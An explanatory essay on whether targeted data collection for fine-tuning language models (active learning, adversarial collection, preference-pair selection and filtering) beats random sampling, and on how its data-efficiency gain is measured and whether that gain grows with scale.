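# Targeted versus random data collection for fine-tuning language models, and whether the advantage grows with scale

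## Random and targeted data collection

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, to teach it a task or a way of responding. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about Germany and Italy (an example from Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning turns such a model into an assistant, and people have to write or judge much of the data for it.

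Fine-tuning data comes in two main forms. A demonstration is an input paired with a good response, and training on demonstrations makes the model more likely to produce similar responses. A preference label records which of two responses to the same input a person judged better. Developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to these labels. It gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*), and the predicted probability that a person chooses response A over response B is e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

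OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard to combine human demonstrations with comparisons of model outputs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. Lambert points out that comparisons are attractive because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. They are still expensive, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a small one. Developers therefore have to choose which inputs and responses to have people label.

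### Random sampling

The simplest way to choose training examples is random sampling, which draws each example independently from one fixed distribution, regardless of what the model already knows. Statisticians call such a sample i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Suppose a software company wants a support assistant. It has 200,000 past customer questions and enough money for its staff to write good answers to 5,000 of them. The company would pick 5,000 questions at random, have its staff answer them, and fine-tune a model on the question-answer pairs.

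According to Lambert, the best training prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use. A random sample of past questions meets this standard automatically if next year's customers ask roughly what last year's did. The company can also set aside a few hundred of the sampled questions to get an unbiased estimate of the assistant's accuracy, which a deliberately skewed sample does not give without some correction.

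If a model already answers four in five questions correctly, about 4,000 of 5,000 new answers to randomly chosen questions will repeat what it can already do. In the essay *What Active Learning Taught Us Then*, vkambati, a practitioner who worked on the problem as a graduate student, writes that "every dollar spent labeling a sample the model already handles is wasted." Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether that money is wasted, since easy questions also keep the training set representative. Random collection can also miss rare questions. If one question in a thousand concerns a particular billing fault, 500 random draws will miss it completely about 61% of the time.

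Most later work on choosing examples descends from *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). Lewis and Gale wanted to sort news headlines into categories that each covered well under 1% of the total. Their method, uncertainty sampling, trains a first classifier on a handful of examples and applies it to every unlabelled headline. A person then labels the few headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to the category is closest to one half, the classifier is retrained, and the process repeats. Starting from 3 positive examples and adding 4 labels a round for 249 rounds, they usually matched with 999 labels what random sampling achieved only with 100,000 or more, and in some cases the ratio reached 500. They treated that figure with caution because, on 6 of the 10 categories, the 999 chosen headlines did better than all 319,463 together, which they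 took as a sign that their classifier made poor use of large training sets. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reviews later research on the idea that a learning algorithm can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels if it chooses its own data. Settles found that most published results supported the idea, though perhaps because researchers seldom publish failures, and that some studies had needed more labels than random sampling did.

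### Four ways of targeting

Targeted collection means choosing which examples to write, label or compare based on how much they are expected to help the current model. The company with the support assistant could do this in four ways, which differ in what it chooses and what it saves.

A company with 200,000 unlabelled questions could choose which ones its staff answer. This is active learning, which descends directly from uncertainty sampling. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop: train on a small labelled set, score the unlabelled pool, send the most informative items to an annotator, retrain, and stop when the budget runs out. The score generally measures either uncertainty, such as whether the assistant gives five different answers when asked five times, or diversity, meaning how much a question differs from those already answered.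 Scoring questions one at a time has a known weakness when a company sends them out in batches, because the 500 most confusing questions may be 500 versions of the same question. Settles reports that taking the top-scoring questions generally did worse than a random batch, and that successful methods force some variety into the selection. Active learning reduces the number of human labels needed but uses extra computing to score the pool and retrain the model, which is worthwhile when questions are plentiful and expert answers are expensive. Researchers now apply it to both demonstrations and preference labels, as the short history in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows.

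The company could also have staff type questions into the current assistant until it gives a bad answer, then supply the right one. Researchers call this adversarial data collection. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid workers 75 cents to read a short Wikipedia passage and write five questions about it. Workers in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that a question-answering model got wrong, so their pay doubled if it got all five wrong. Such a bonus also rewards unclear questions. The researchers had a separate group check about a fifth of the output, and they discarded everything from any worker for whom at least 20% of the checked examples were faulty.

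In the dynamic version of this method, developers retrain the model on each round of new examples and then have people try to fool the improved model. This is again meant to make each human-written example more useful, but *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) estimates that each one costs about twice as much as an ordinary example. The method therefore saves money only if it reaches the same accuracy with less than about half as many examples.

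A company with a working product can use feedback from its users to find some failures without paying anyone to provoke them. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's assistant NVInfo, which has about 800 users a week, collected 1,224 user ratings, 495 of them thumbs-down. In one failure, the system sent a question about vacation days at NVIDIA Canada to the part of the assistant that handles holidays instead of the part that handles company policies. But such ratings are an imprecise way to find specific faults. Of the 495 complaints, 26 came from routing errors like this one and an estimated 16 from faulty rewording of the user's question, so more than nine in ten fell outside the two faults the developers had set out to fix.

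When collecting preference labels, researchers can also choose which pairs of answers people compare. The assistant can produce a dozen replies to one customer question, but most pairs of those replies teach it little, such as two polite replies with the same content or a good reply beside an obviously broken one. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure that starts with a large random batch of prompts. The latest version of the model generates a pair of replies to each prompt, the pairs are ranked by how useful a label would be, and people label only the top-ranked pairs. The model is then fine-tuned on those labels, and the process repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

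Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, target only the replies. Their algorithm works through a randomly ordered list of prompts and uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose two replies to each one for comparison. This keeps the mix of customer questions intact, whereas active learning and adversarial writing both distort it. Targeting either questions or replies reduces the number of human choices needed. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report results that match or beat those of fixed, non-adaptive datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

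Finally, suppose the company's staff have already answered 50,000 questions over the years. It could train on the best 5,000 and ignore the rest. This is data selection, or filtering: deciding which of the available examples go into the training set, in the sense that Albalak, Elazar and Xie (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, give the term. The company has paid for the labels already, so filtering mainly saves training compute. (It can also improve the model, if some of the old answers are bad.)

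Even the saving in compute depends on how the company scores the examples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested several difficulty scores. Some need only one pass of the model over the data, such as perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Others track how the model's probability for the right answer changes during training, so a developer can compute them only after fine-tuning on the full dataset, which filtering is meant to avoid. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that selection often cost more than fine-tuning on the full dataset.

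Targeted selection can reduce both annotation and training costs. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) sets separate budgets for annotation and training. In tests on medical, legal and financial tasks, its method had experts label 20–30% of an unlabelled pool, then fine-tuned on only 10–15% of the pool. For most developers, though, labelling is probably the more important cost to reduce. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that this holds even for the largest models, and cite a Bloomberg report that the labelling company Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024. If a language model can supply acceptable labels, each label costs much less, so needing fewer of them saves much less money.

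### Two claims and three views

This much is common ground: careful choice can sometimes do better than chance. Two stronger claims are in dispute.

One claim about targeted data collection is that its advantage over random sampling grows with the size of the dataset. This advantage is usually measured by the data-efficiency gain, the amount of data that random sampling needs to reach a given accuracy divided by the amount that the targeted strategy needs. A constant gain of 10 would cut labeling costs by nine-tenths whether a company was buying a thousand labels or a million. If the gain grows, targeting saves a larger share for those who collect more data. Asghari and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim. In experiments that used a large reward model in place of human judges, their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000, a gain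 of more than 10. By extrapolation, they project that with 1 million choices it would match ordinary RLHF trained on 1 billion, a gain of 1,000.

"Size" can also refer to the candidate pool, the set from which a method selects examples. *InstructDiff* (2026), which concerns filtering, reports that training on a selected 10% of a 100,000-example pool beat random selection by 6.7% and training on the full pool by 9.7%, and that the gains increased with larger pools. Asghari and colleagues instead vary the label budget, the number of human choices paid for. The support company could double its file of old questions without buying any more answers, and a result about the effect of a larger file would not settle the effect of buying more answers.

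The other claim is that curation matters more as models become more capable, even if the amount of data stays the same. In the running example, a stronger assistant already handles more of the questions in a random draw, so it learns something new from fewer of the staff's answers. Some evidence supports this. In experiments on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) found that examples to which the model assigned low probability became more useful as models grew, provided that training went on long enough. Small models did better on high-probability examples. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that in pretraining, the initial stage before fine-tuning, sufficiently large and well-trained models did best with no filter. Both studies use parameter count as a convenient but crude proxy for capability.

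If the advantage of targeted over random data collection grows with the number of labels, it need not also grow with model size, and vice versa. For example, the advantage could increase with every thousand labels on one model, yet be no larger on a model ten times the size.

Researchers hold three broad views on whether the advantage of targeted data collection grows with scale. Some, such as Asghari and colleagues, think it does, because well-chosen data changes the rate at which a model improves, so the gap widens as data accumulates. Others, including Pandia and colleagues, find random sampling hard to beat. They stress coverage, meaning how well the chosen examples represent the whole range of inputs, which a random sample tends to provide without extra effort. A third view is that the answer depends on how much data there is, how accurate its labels are, and how reliably the selector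 can tell useful examples from useless ones. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) works this out mathematically for a simplified classification problem.

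## Measuring the data needed to reach a target accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether targeting's advantage grows partly because they measure different things. The most direct measure compares each strategy's data-to-target, the size of the smallest dataset with which it reaches a stated accuracy. Suppose the support company wants an assistant that answers 90% of its test questions correctly, and that this takes at least 2,000 carefully chosen questions or 8,000 random ones. The data-efficiency gain is random sampling's data-to-target divided by targeting's, which here is 4. A gain of 1 means that both strategies needed the same amount of data, and a gain below 1 means that targeting needed more.

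Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, formally define the gain from active learning. For each strategy, they take the largest number of labels at which the expected error is still at least ε, then divide the number for random sampling by the number for active learning. They illustrate this with a classifier that has to separate two clouds of points, one per class. When the clouds were far apart, uncertainty sampling needed about 200 labels to match what random sampling achieved with about 1,000, a gain of 5. When the clouds overlapped heavily, the gain stayed below 1.1. Since the algorithm was the same in both cases, a gain means little without the task and target error it was measured at.

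Ioannou, Passali and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, measured data-to-target directly for two models on three summarization datasets. Their target was 90% of the score each model reaches when trained on the full dataset. Their method looks for unlabelled documents similar to the ones the model currently handles worst. On one of the six combinations of model and dataset, it needed 50 labels where random sampling needed 100, a gain of 2. On another, it needed 2,000 labels where random sampling needed 1,600, a gain of 0.8. On three more, the gain was 1 or very close to it, and on the sixth the method never reached the target.

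Most papers instead report the difference in accuracy when both strategies get the same number of examples. On a plot of accuracy against dataset size, this difference is the vertical distance between the two learning curves, while the gain, measured in data needed to reach a target accuracy, is a horizontal distance. The slope of the random curve determines how the two distances relate. Where that curve is nearly flat, random sampling needs a lot more data to make up even one point of accuracy.

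### Two power-law curves

Over much of their length, many learning curves follow the power law error = c / n^b, where n is the number of examples, c is a constant and b sets how fast error falls. That part of the curve is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic.

Let the two strategies share the same c but have different exponents. They reach the same error when

c / n_random^b_random = c / n_targeted^b_targeted.

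Cancelling c and solving for the random dataset gives n_random = n_targeted^(b_targeted / b_random). Dividing by n_targeted gives the gain:

gain = n_targeted^(b_targeted / b_random − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every size. That gain is 1 if the constants are also equal. If the constants differ, the formula is multiplied by (c_random / c_targeted)^(1 / b_random), which does not depend on n but can be large. For example, when b is 0.10, a targeted strategy that makes 10% fewer errors than random collection at every size has a gain of about 2.9. If the exponents differ, the gain grows without limit or shrinks toward zero as n increases.

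Take c = 1, b_random = 0.10 and b_targeted = 0.15.

| Examples per strategy | Random error | Targeted error | Gap at equal data | Random examples needed to match targeting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.1% | 50.1% | 13.0 points | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 39.8% | 25.1% | 14.7 points | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 25.1% | 12.6% | 12.5 points | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples, the gain rises tenfold while the accuracy gap narrows by about two points. The gap peaks at roughly 3,300 examples. Whether the same two curves show the advantage of targeting growing or shrinking with scale therefore depends on which measure is used. The gap must eventually close because both errors approach zero, but the gain has no such limit.

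A company with money for 10,000 labels wants to know how much better targeted collection will make its assistant, which is the vertical distance between the two curves. A company that cannot launch below a certain accuracy wants to know how many fewer labels it will need, which is the horizontal distance. A very large horizontal gain can describe a saving that nobody would have made, since no developer would have bought a billion random labels to match a million targeted ones. The 1,000-fold gain that Asghari and colleagues project is of this kind. They fit a power law to the rate at which each strategy's model loses to a baseline model and extend both curves well past the data.

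A strategy needs much more data to reach a target accuracy when its exponent b is small. Halving its error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 1,024 times when b is 0.10 and about 102 times when b is 0.15. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) did this calculation for several kinds of model by solving each fitted curve for a target error. Speech recognition needed 33 times more data to reach the target, while language models that predict one character at a time needed 971 times more because their exponents were smaller.

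The power law is an assumption that does not always hold. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) assumes that a learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it appears. If customers ask K kinds of question equally often, the share still unseen after n random draws is (1 − 1/K)^n, which falls exponentially. A power law appears when a few kinds are common and a long tail of others are rare. With K equally common kinds, a selector that never repeats a kind has a gain of about 1.4 when half the questions are still unseen and about 4.7 when only 1% are. This gain also grows as the target gets stricter, but far more slowly than in the table. Novikov's model leaves out generalization from one kind of question to another, which is much of what language models do, so it is better evidence about the shape of the curves than about the size of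 any gain.

### When the random curve flattens

Real learning curves usually flatten before they reach zero error. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) models fine-tuning loss as a power law plus a constant, the irreducible loss, which more data cannot reduce.

If the two strategies level off at different errors, the gain can become very large even when both learn at the same rate. Suppose that targeted error is 10% + 1/√n and random error is 12% + 1/√n. Both approach their floors at the same rate, and the targeted model is exactly two points better at every dataset size. To reach 15% error, targeting needs 400 examples and random sampling about 1,100, a gain of 2.8. At 13% the gain is 9. At 12.5% it is 25, because random sampling needs 40,000 examples and targeting only 1,600. At 12% the gain is infinite, because random sampling never reaches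 that error. Mussmann and Liang have to assume in their theory that both strategies converge to the same error, because otherwise the ratio tends to zero or infinity.

Fitting pure power laws to these curves between 1,100 and 40,000 examples would give exponents of about 0.05 for random sampling and 0.06 for targeting. Extrapolating those fits would predict a gain that keeps growing at a steady rate, when the random curve has actually hit its floor. An apparently growing gain is therefore a reason to check whether the random curve is flattening, and why. Worse labels on the random examples, or a training run too short to absorb a large random dataset, would flatten that curve for reasons unrelated to how the examples were chosen.

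### Three meanings of dataset size

In a claim about scale, "size" can mean the number of labels bought, the size of the pool from which a strategy chooses, or the fraction of a fixed dataset that the strategy keeps. Enlarging the pool at a fixed label budget lets the strategy select more strictly, which should help if its selection criterion is good.

Targeted selection from a fixed dataset becomes less selective as it keeps a larger fraction of the examples. Pandia and colleagues, for example, trained on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75% of each of three sets of multiple-choice questions. At 100%, the targeted and random training sets would be identical, so targeting would have no advantage. Experiments like this show how the advantage of filtering changes with the fraction kept, but they can't show what would happen if a company kept buying labels for new questions from an endless supply.

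A fixed pool also limits the measurable gain. Random sampling cannot use more examples than the pool holds, so when both strategies reach the target, the gain is at most the pool size divided by the number of examples the targeted strategy used. The limit is 100 for a strategy that uses 1% of the pool, 10 for one that uses 10%, and 1.33 for one that uses 75%. The support company has 200,000 old questions, so the limit is 40 with 5,000 answers and 2 with 100,000. This limit does not apply when a chosen subset beats the whole pool, as Lewis and Gale's 999 headlines did on some categories. Random sampling then never reaches the target, and the gain has no finite value.

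The limited size of the data pool affects a large part of the literature. Comparing methods with real annotators would mean labelling a separate dataset for every method, which *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) explains academic researchers cannot afford. Instead, they take a labelled dataset, hide the labels and reveal each one when a method selects that example. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), the strategies' curves on a dataset of spoken letters separate early and then converge as labelling continues. The paper suggests that returns diminish once the labels cover the data well enough. That may be right, but the curves would also converge if the pool were running out, because the strategies would end up with mostly the same examples. Testing whether the gain grows with the number of labels bought requires a pool many times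 larger than the experiment's largest labelling budget.

### Running a fair comparison

Testing whether an advantage grows requires measurements at several dataset sizes. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* criticizes papers that tabulate only the final model's results, which leave out performance at smaller budgets. The budgets should also grow by a constant factor, because learning curves are nearly straight on logarithmic axes, and equally spaced budgets put most of the measurements on the flat part of the curve. Asghari and colleagues make the same point about published RLHF plots, whose linear axes hide differences in how methods scale. *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (2026), a benchmark for models of gene clusters, starts at 16 labels and multiplies the budget by about 1.4 each round until the whole pool is labelled. Its summary score, the area under the learning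 curve from 16 to 256 labels, gives every doubling of the budget equal weight.

Each point on the curve needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which examples random sampling draws and how training begins. The gain is very sensitive to noise. In the worked case above, where random sampling has 25% error after a million examples, mismeasuring the targeted model's error by one percentage point changes the number of random examples needed to match it by a third to a half. Errors of that size are normal: when Je and Raffel (2025) repeated their fine-tuning with new seeds in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, accuracy on a typical task moved by two to three points at 50 examples and by about one point at 5,000.

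*DISCOVER* (2026), which selects training questions for models that handle both images and text, shows how a single run can mislead. With 5% of the data, random selection beat it in the first run. Over three runs, however, *DISCOVER* averaged 12.9 and random selection averaged 10.0. The standard deviation of *DISCOVER*'s scores was 2.3, so its loss in the first run was within the noise. With 10% of the data, it won all three runs, by about three points on average.

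Researchers should fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding runs until the answer looks right biases the result toward the answer they wanted. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), a study of image models that detect camouflaged objects, specified before the runs that a difference would count only if it exceeded the spread across seeds and had the same direction in all of them. With eight seeds per strategy, synthetic images aimed at the model's uncertain cases beat random ones by 0.0024, about a third of the required margin. When the researchers wanted more seeds, they ran a separate campaign instead of adding to the finished one. They also trained a model that they expected to be clearly worse, to check that the design could detect a real difference.

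The same study found that the number of training steps can also distort comparisons between strategies. Its schedule fixed the steps per pass, so new images replaced old ones in training instead of adding to them. With many other schedules, a larger dataset automatically gets more training. If two strategies train for different numbers of steps at the same data budget, part of the difference in their results comes from the amount of training. In this study, targeting still showed no advantage when the number of steps was allowed to grow.

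Random sampling should also be tuned as carefully as the method it is compared with. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, tuned a few settings of an image classifier, such as its learning rate, once per experiment. With this modest tuning, random sampling beat the results originally reported for several recent active-learning methods on two standard datasets. Much of those methods' reported advantage probably came from comparison with a badly configured baseline. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, ran more than 4.6 million combinations of settings and found that even which software implementation of a given strategy they used had a surprising influence on the results.

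Tuning also requires labels. Lüth and colleagues set aside a validation set five times the size of the starting budget, which a company would have to pay to label. They also point out that a company cannot find out which strategy works best on its own data without labelling a separate dataset for each one, which would defeat the purpose of saving labels. It has to rely on results from other tasks, so those tasks need to be varied and include rare categories and several starting budgets.

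Both models must also be evaluated on the same test set, chosen independently of both strategies. For the support company, that means a random sample of real customer questions, set aside before any targeting begins. A test made of questions the selector found difficult measures performance only on that kind of question, and it will tend to favor the targeted model, which trained on similar material.

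The comparison should include the cost of labeling as well as the number of labels. If a targeted label costs twice as much as a random one, as adversarially written examples roughly do, then needing a quarter as many examples only halves the cost. Selection time can also add to the cost. In the experiments of Ioannou and colleagues, the slowest strategy took nearly 18 minutes to choose each batch of ten documents, while their own took 1.6 seconds.

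The source of the labels can reverse the result. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares ways of training a TikTok hate speech detector. Buying 530 actively chosen human labels cost $44, while having a language model label 25,000 comments cost $29. The human-labeled set was 47 times smaller but cost about 50% more, and it gave clearly worse results on three of the four models tested.

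### Predicting data-to-target in advance

These methods measure the data needed to reach a target only after someone has paid for the labels, but a company would prefer to know beforehand. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews the usual approach, which is to label a small sample, fit a curve, and extrapolate to the point where further labels are no longer worth their price. The fit needs several training runs, and an error in the exponent leads to a much larger error in the estimate.

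In a December 2025 paper, Je and Raffel tried to predict how a model's performance rises with the number of fine-tuning examples, using only 32 labels and no fine-tuning. They first measured real curves by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and general language understanding. For each task they used 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples. The curves varied widely. Some tasks improved with as few as 50 examples, while others barely improved until the model had seen many more. Most levelled off by 2,500 to 5,000 examples, and going to 10,000 added very little. The model's performance before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how much data it would need.

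They summarize each curve by the area under it, which they call the task's data efficiency, with accuracy rescaled so that 0 is the untrained model and 1 is the best attainable performance, usually taken from human scores. (This describes one task under random sampling, unlike Mussmann and Liang's ratio, which compares two strategies.) To predict the area, they run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, take the tenth on which it is least confident, and label 32 of those. They compute the gradient for each of the 32, which is the direction in which training on that example would change the model's weights, and measure how similar the directions are for each pair. If the difficult examples would all change the weights in similar directions, training on a few of them should produce most of the improvement. If the directions conflict, the model will need more examples. A linear regression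 fitted on the other 29 tasks converts the typical similarity into a predicted area, and a simple formula converts the area into a curve.

The predicted area was off by 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.391 for a baseline that assumed no improvement before 5,000 examples. The number of labels saved is a more useful measure of the prediction. To reach 90% of the best attainable performance, a developer who buys 5,000 labels at the outset wastes about 2,600 of them on average. One who buys in small steps wastes none but has to run five extra rounds of fine-tuning. A developer who uses the prediction wastes about 700 labels and runs one extra round, on average. The saving is largest for modest targets. At 95%, a developer using the prediction wastes about 1,100 labels, compared with 1,700 when buying all 5,000 at the outset, because the curves are nearly flat there and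 a small error in predicted performance causes a large error in the predicted number of labels.

The method also requires a guess at the curve's final performance level. On two broad exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and MedMCQA, the model was still below about 75% of human level after 10,000 examples, and the predictions were less accurate. The regression has to be refitted for each model, and the relationship was weaker for the other two models in the study. Because every training set was a random draw, the method can predict only the curve for random sampling. A company could use it before starting to estimate how much randomly sampled data it would need to reach a target, but it would have to measure the targeted curve to calculate the gain from targeting.

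### What a headline ratio can mix together

In August 2025, two Google employees published a much larger figure in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025). They fine-tuned language models to recognize advertisements that break Google's policies, such as clickbait. They cut the training data from 100,000 examples to under 500, and the models' agreement with human experts stayed the same or improved by up to 65%.

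Crowd workers supplied the 100,000 labels, about 95% of which were for harmless ads. Experts labelled the smaller set. An untuned language model first sorted a large collection of ads into clickbait and benign. The researchers then grouped similar ads and looked for overlaps between the two categories. From these overlaps, they picked pairs of near-identical ads that the model had labelled differently and sent them to pairs of experts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the experts' answers and repeated the process five or six times, ending with 250 to 450 training examples, of which about 40% were violations.

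The experiments used two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion), on an easier and a harder task. Scores are given as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-1, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
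| Nano-1, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Nano-2, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Nano-2, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The improvement on Nano-2 is large, but it is hard to use as evidence about targeting because three things changed at once. The labels became much more accurate, since the crowd workers had agreed with the experts only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of violations rose from 5% to 40%, which could help a classifier even if someone had picked the violations at random. The examples were also better chosen. To separate these effects, Google's researchers would have needed experts to label 450 random ads, or crowd workers to label the 450 chosen ones, and they report neither experiment. They do write that their method reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts' agreement is above about 0.8, which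 suggests that better labels caused much of the improvement.

The ratio also doesn't measure a gain in data efficiency. The researchers used the 100,000 crowd-labelled examples they had and did not look for the smallest crowd-labelled dataset that performs equally well. If the crowd-trained models had levelled off after 5,000 examples, the true ratio would be twenty times smaller. This is a particular worry for Nano-1 on the harder task, where both versions scored 0.13, not far above chance, and a much smaller dataset could probably have given the same result. Nano-2 has the opposite problem. Its crowd-trained version never reached the curated version's score, so the gain at that target has no finite value.

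The test set was also unrepresentative. The researchers split each batch of expert labels at random between training and evaluation, so they tested the models on ads that the selection process had picked as confusing. The results therefore do not show how either model would perform on real traffic, where fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait. The evaluation labels also added to the cost. The easier task used about 250 of them and roughly 400 training labels, and because two experts labelled each ad, that came to some 1,300 expert judgements.

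In the experiments, the reduction was from 100,000 to between 250 and 450, or about 220 to 400 times. The figure of 10,000 in the title refers to production systems built on bigger models, for which Krause and Chang give no dataset sizes or scores.

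## The view that the advantage grows with scale

The data-efficiency gain grows with the number of labels bought if well-chosen examples stay useful while random ones become less useful as the model improves. Researchers have three main reasons to expect this: binary search, how rare mistakes become in a good model, and the redundancy of large datasets.

### Binary search

Suppose the support company's staff approve small refunds on the spot and send larger ones to a manager. Nobody has written down the cut-off, so the assistant has to learn it from past requests that staff label "approve" or "ask a manager". If the amounts are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and staff label *n* randomly chosen requests, the nearest labelled request on either side of the cut-off is typically about 1/*n* away. Locating the cut-off to within 0.001 therefore takes about 1,000 labels, and to within 0.000001 about 1,000,000.

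Staff could instead start with a request from the middle of the scale. If it needs a manager, the cut-off is in the lower half, and they label the middle of that half next. Each label halves the remaining range, so 10 labels narrow it about 1,000 times and 20 labels about 1,000,000 times. The gain is 100-fold at the looser target and 50,000-fold at the stricter one. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general rule that, for cut-offs, binary search needs log₂(*m*) + 1 labels to match what random sampling achieves with *m*.

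Binary search needs fewer labels than random sampling but just as much raw data. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* analyses a version in which the learner collects as many unlabelled points as random sampling would have labelled, sorts them, and searches among them. After labelling about 18 of its 200,000 past requests, the company would have nothing useful left to label.

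The speed-up also disappears in problems that look only slightly harder. In Dasgupta's example, data points are spread around a circle and a straight line separates the two categories. If the line cuts off a small arc containing 0.1% of the points, the arc could be in any of 1,000 places that don't overlap, and a label from outside it rules out only one of them. No label splits the possibilities in half, so the learner needs about 500 labels on average to find the arc, however it chooses them.

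Refunds would have this problem if managers reviewed only amounts within some unknown band. Once staff find one request inside the band, binary search quickly locates both ends. Finding that first request takes about 10 random labels if the band covers 10% of requests, but about 1,000 if it covers 0.1%. In the second case, the advantage is gone at a target precision of 0.001. The same algorithm can therefore give an enormous gain or none, depending on how wide the band turns out to be.

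A larger pool sometimes helps. In another of Dasgupta's examples, labelling a few unusual points restores the speed-up because they split the possibilities in half. If such points are one in a million, the learner needs about a million unlabelled points to find one.

The saving also holds in some harder problems. If the data are spread evenly around a center and the boundary passes through it, both categories are always common, and the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, even in many dimensions. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) extends this result to a broad family of distributions that includes the normal distribution, using an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. These results assume correct labels, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that an exponential saving is impossible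 in general when labels are noisy.

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, studied a way to make finding the band easier. Their learner can ask a person for an example that the current classifier gets wrong, as well as for labels. Someone building a hate speech filter, for instance, can find plenty of hate speech with a web search, while a random batch of text may contain none. In the refund case, a single example from inside the band reduces the number of labels needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. This is a good argument for having people look for failures, as they do in adversarial data collection. But if the rule has several separate bands, the learner needs at least one example from each, so the number of searches grows with the number of bands.

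Much of what a support assistant has to learn probably looks like many separate bands, because learning the refund cut-off doesn't help it with password resets. Binary search could then finish each topic with few examples once someone has found it, but finding all the topics would still take many.

### Rarer mistakes

Few tasks have a clean boundary to search for, but mistakes become rarer as any model improves. To collect 100 examples that a model gets wrong, a company sampling at random must check about 1,000 examples if the error rate is 10%, and about 100,000 if it is 0.1%. A method that selected only failures would need 100 in both cases, so its advantage over random sampling would grow from 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

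Mussmann and Liang worked out a version of this argument for logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each example a probability *p* of belonging to a category. How much a label narrows down the classifier's weights is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). An example on the boundary, where *p* is 0.5, scores 0.25, while one that the classifier is 99% sure about scores about 0.01. Uncertainty sampling picks examples near the boundary, so

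gain ≈ 0.25 / (average of *p*(1 − *p*) over random examples).

If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, that average lies between half its error rate and its full error rate. Under some simplifying assumptions about the data, the gain is therefore between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error). The gain is 2.5 to 5 at 10% error, 25 to 50 at 1%, and 250 to 500 at 0.1%.

In a comparison of uncertainty sampling with random sampling on 21 public datasets, with a budget of 1,000 labels each, the gain correlated strongly (0.79) with one divided by the error rate. The gain was at least 3 on every dataset where the error was below 10%.

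However, the error in this formula is the limiting error, which the classifier would reach with unlimited data. It is fixed for a given task and model, so the formula predicts that the gain levels off as labels accumulate. With a limiting error of 10%, targeting would end up 2.5 to 5 times as efficient whether the company bought a hundred thousand labels or a million. Mussmann and Liang's result is good evidence that targeting helps more on tasks a model can learn almost perfectly, but it predicts a gain that keeps growing with the number of labels only if the limiting error is zero, as in the refund example.

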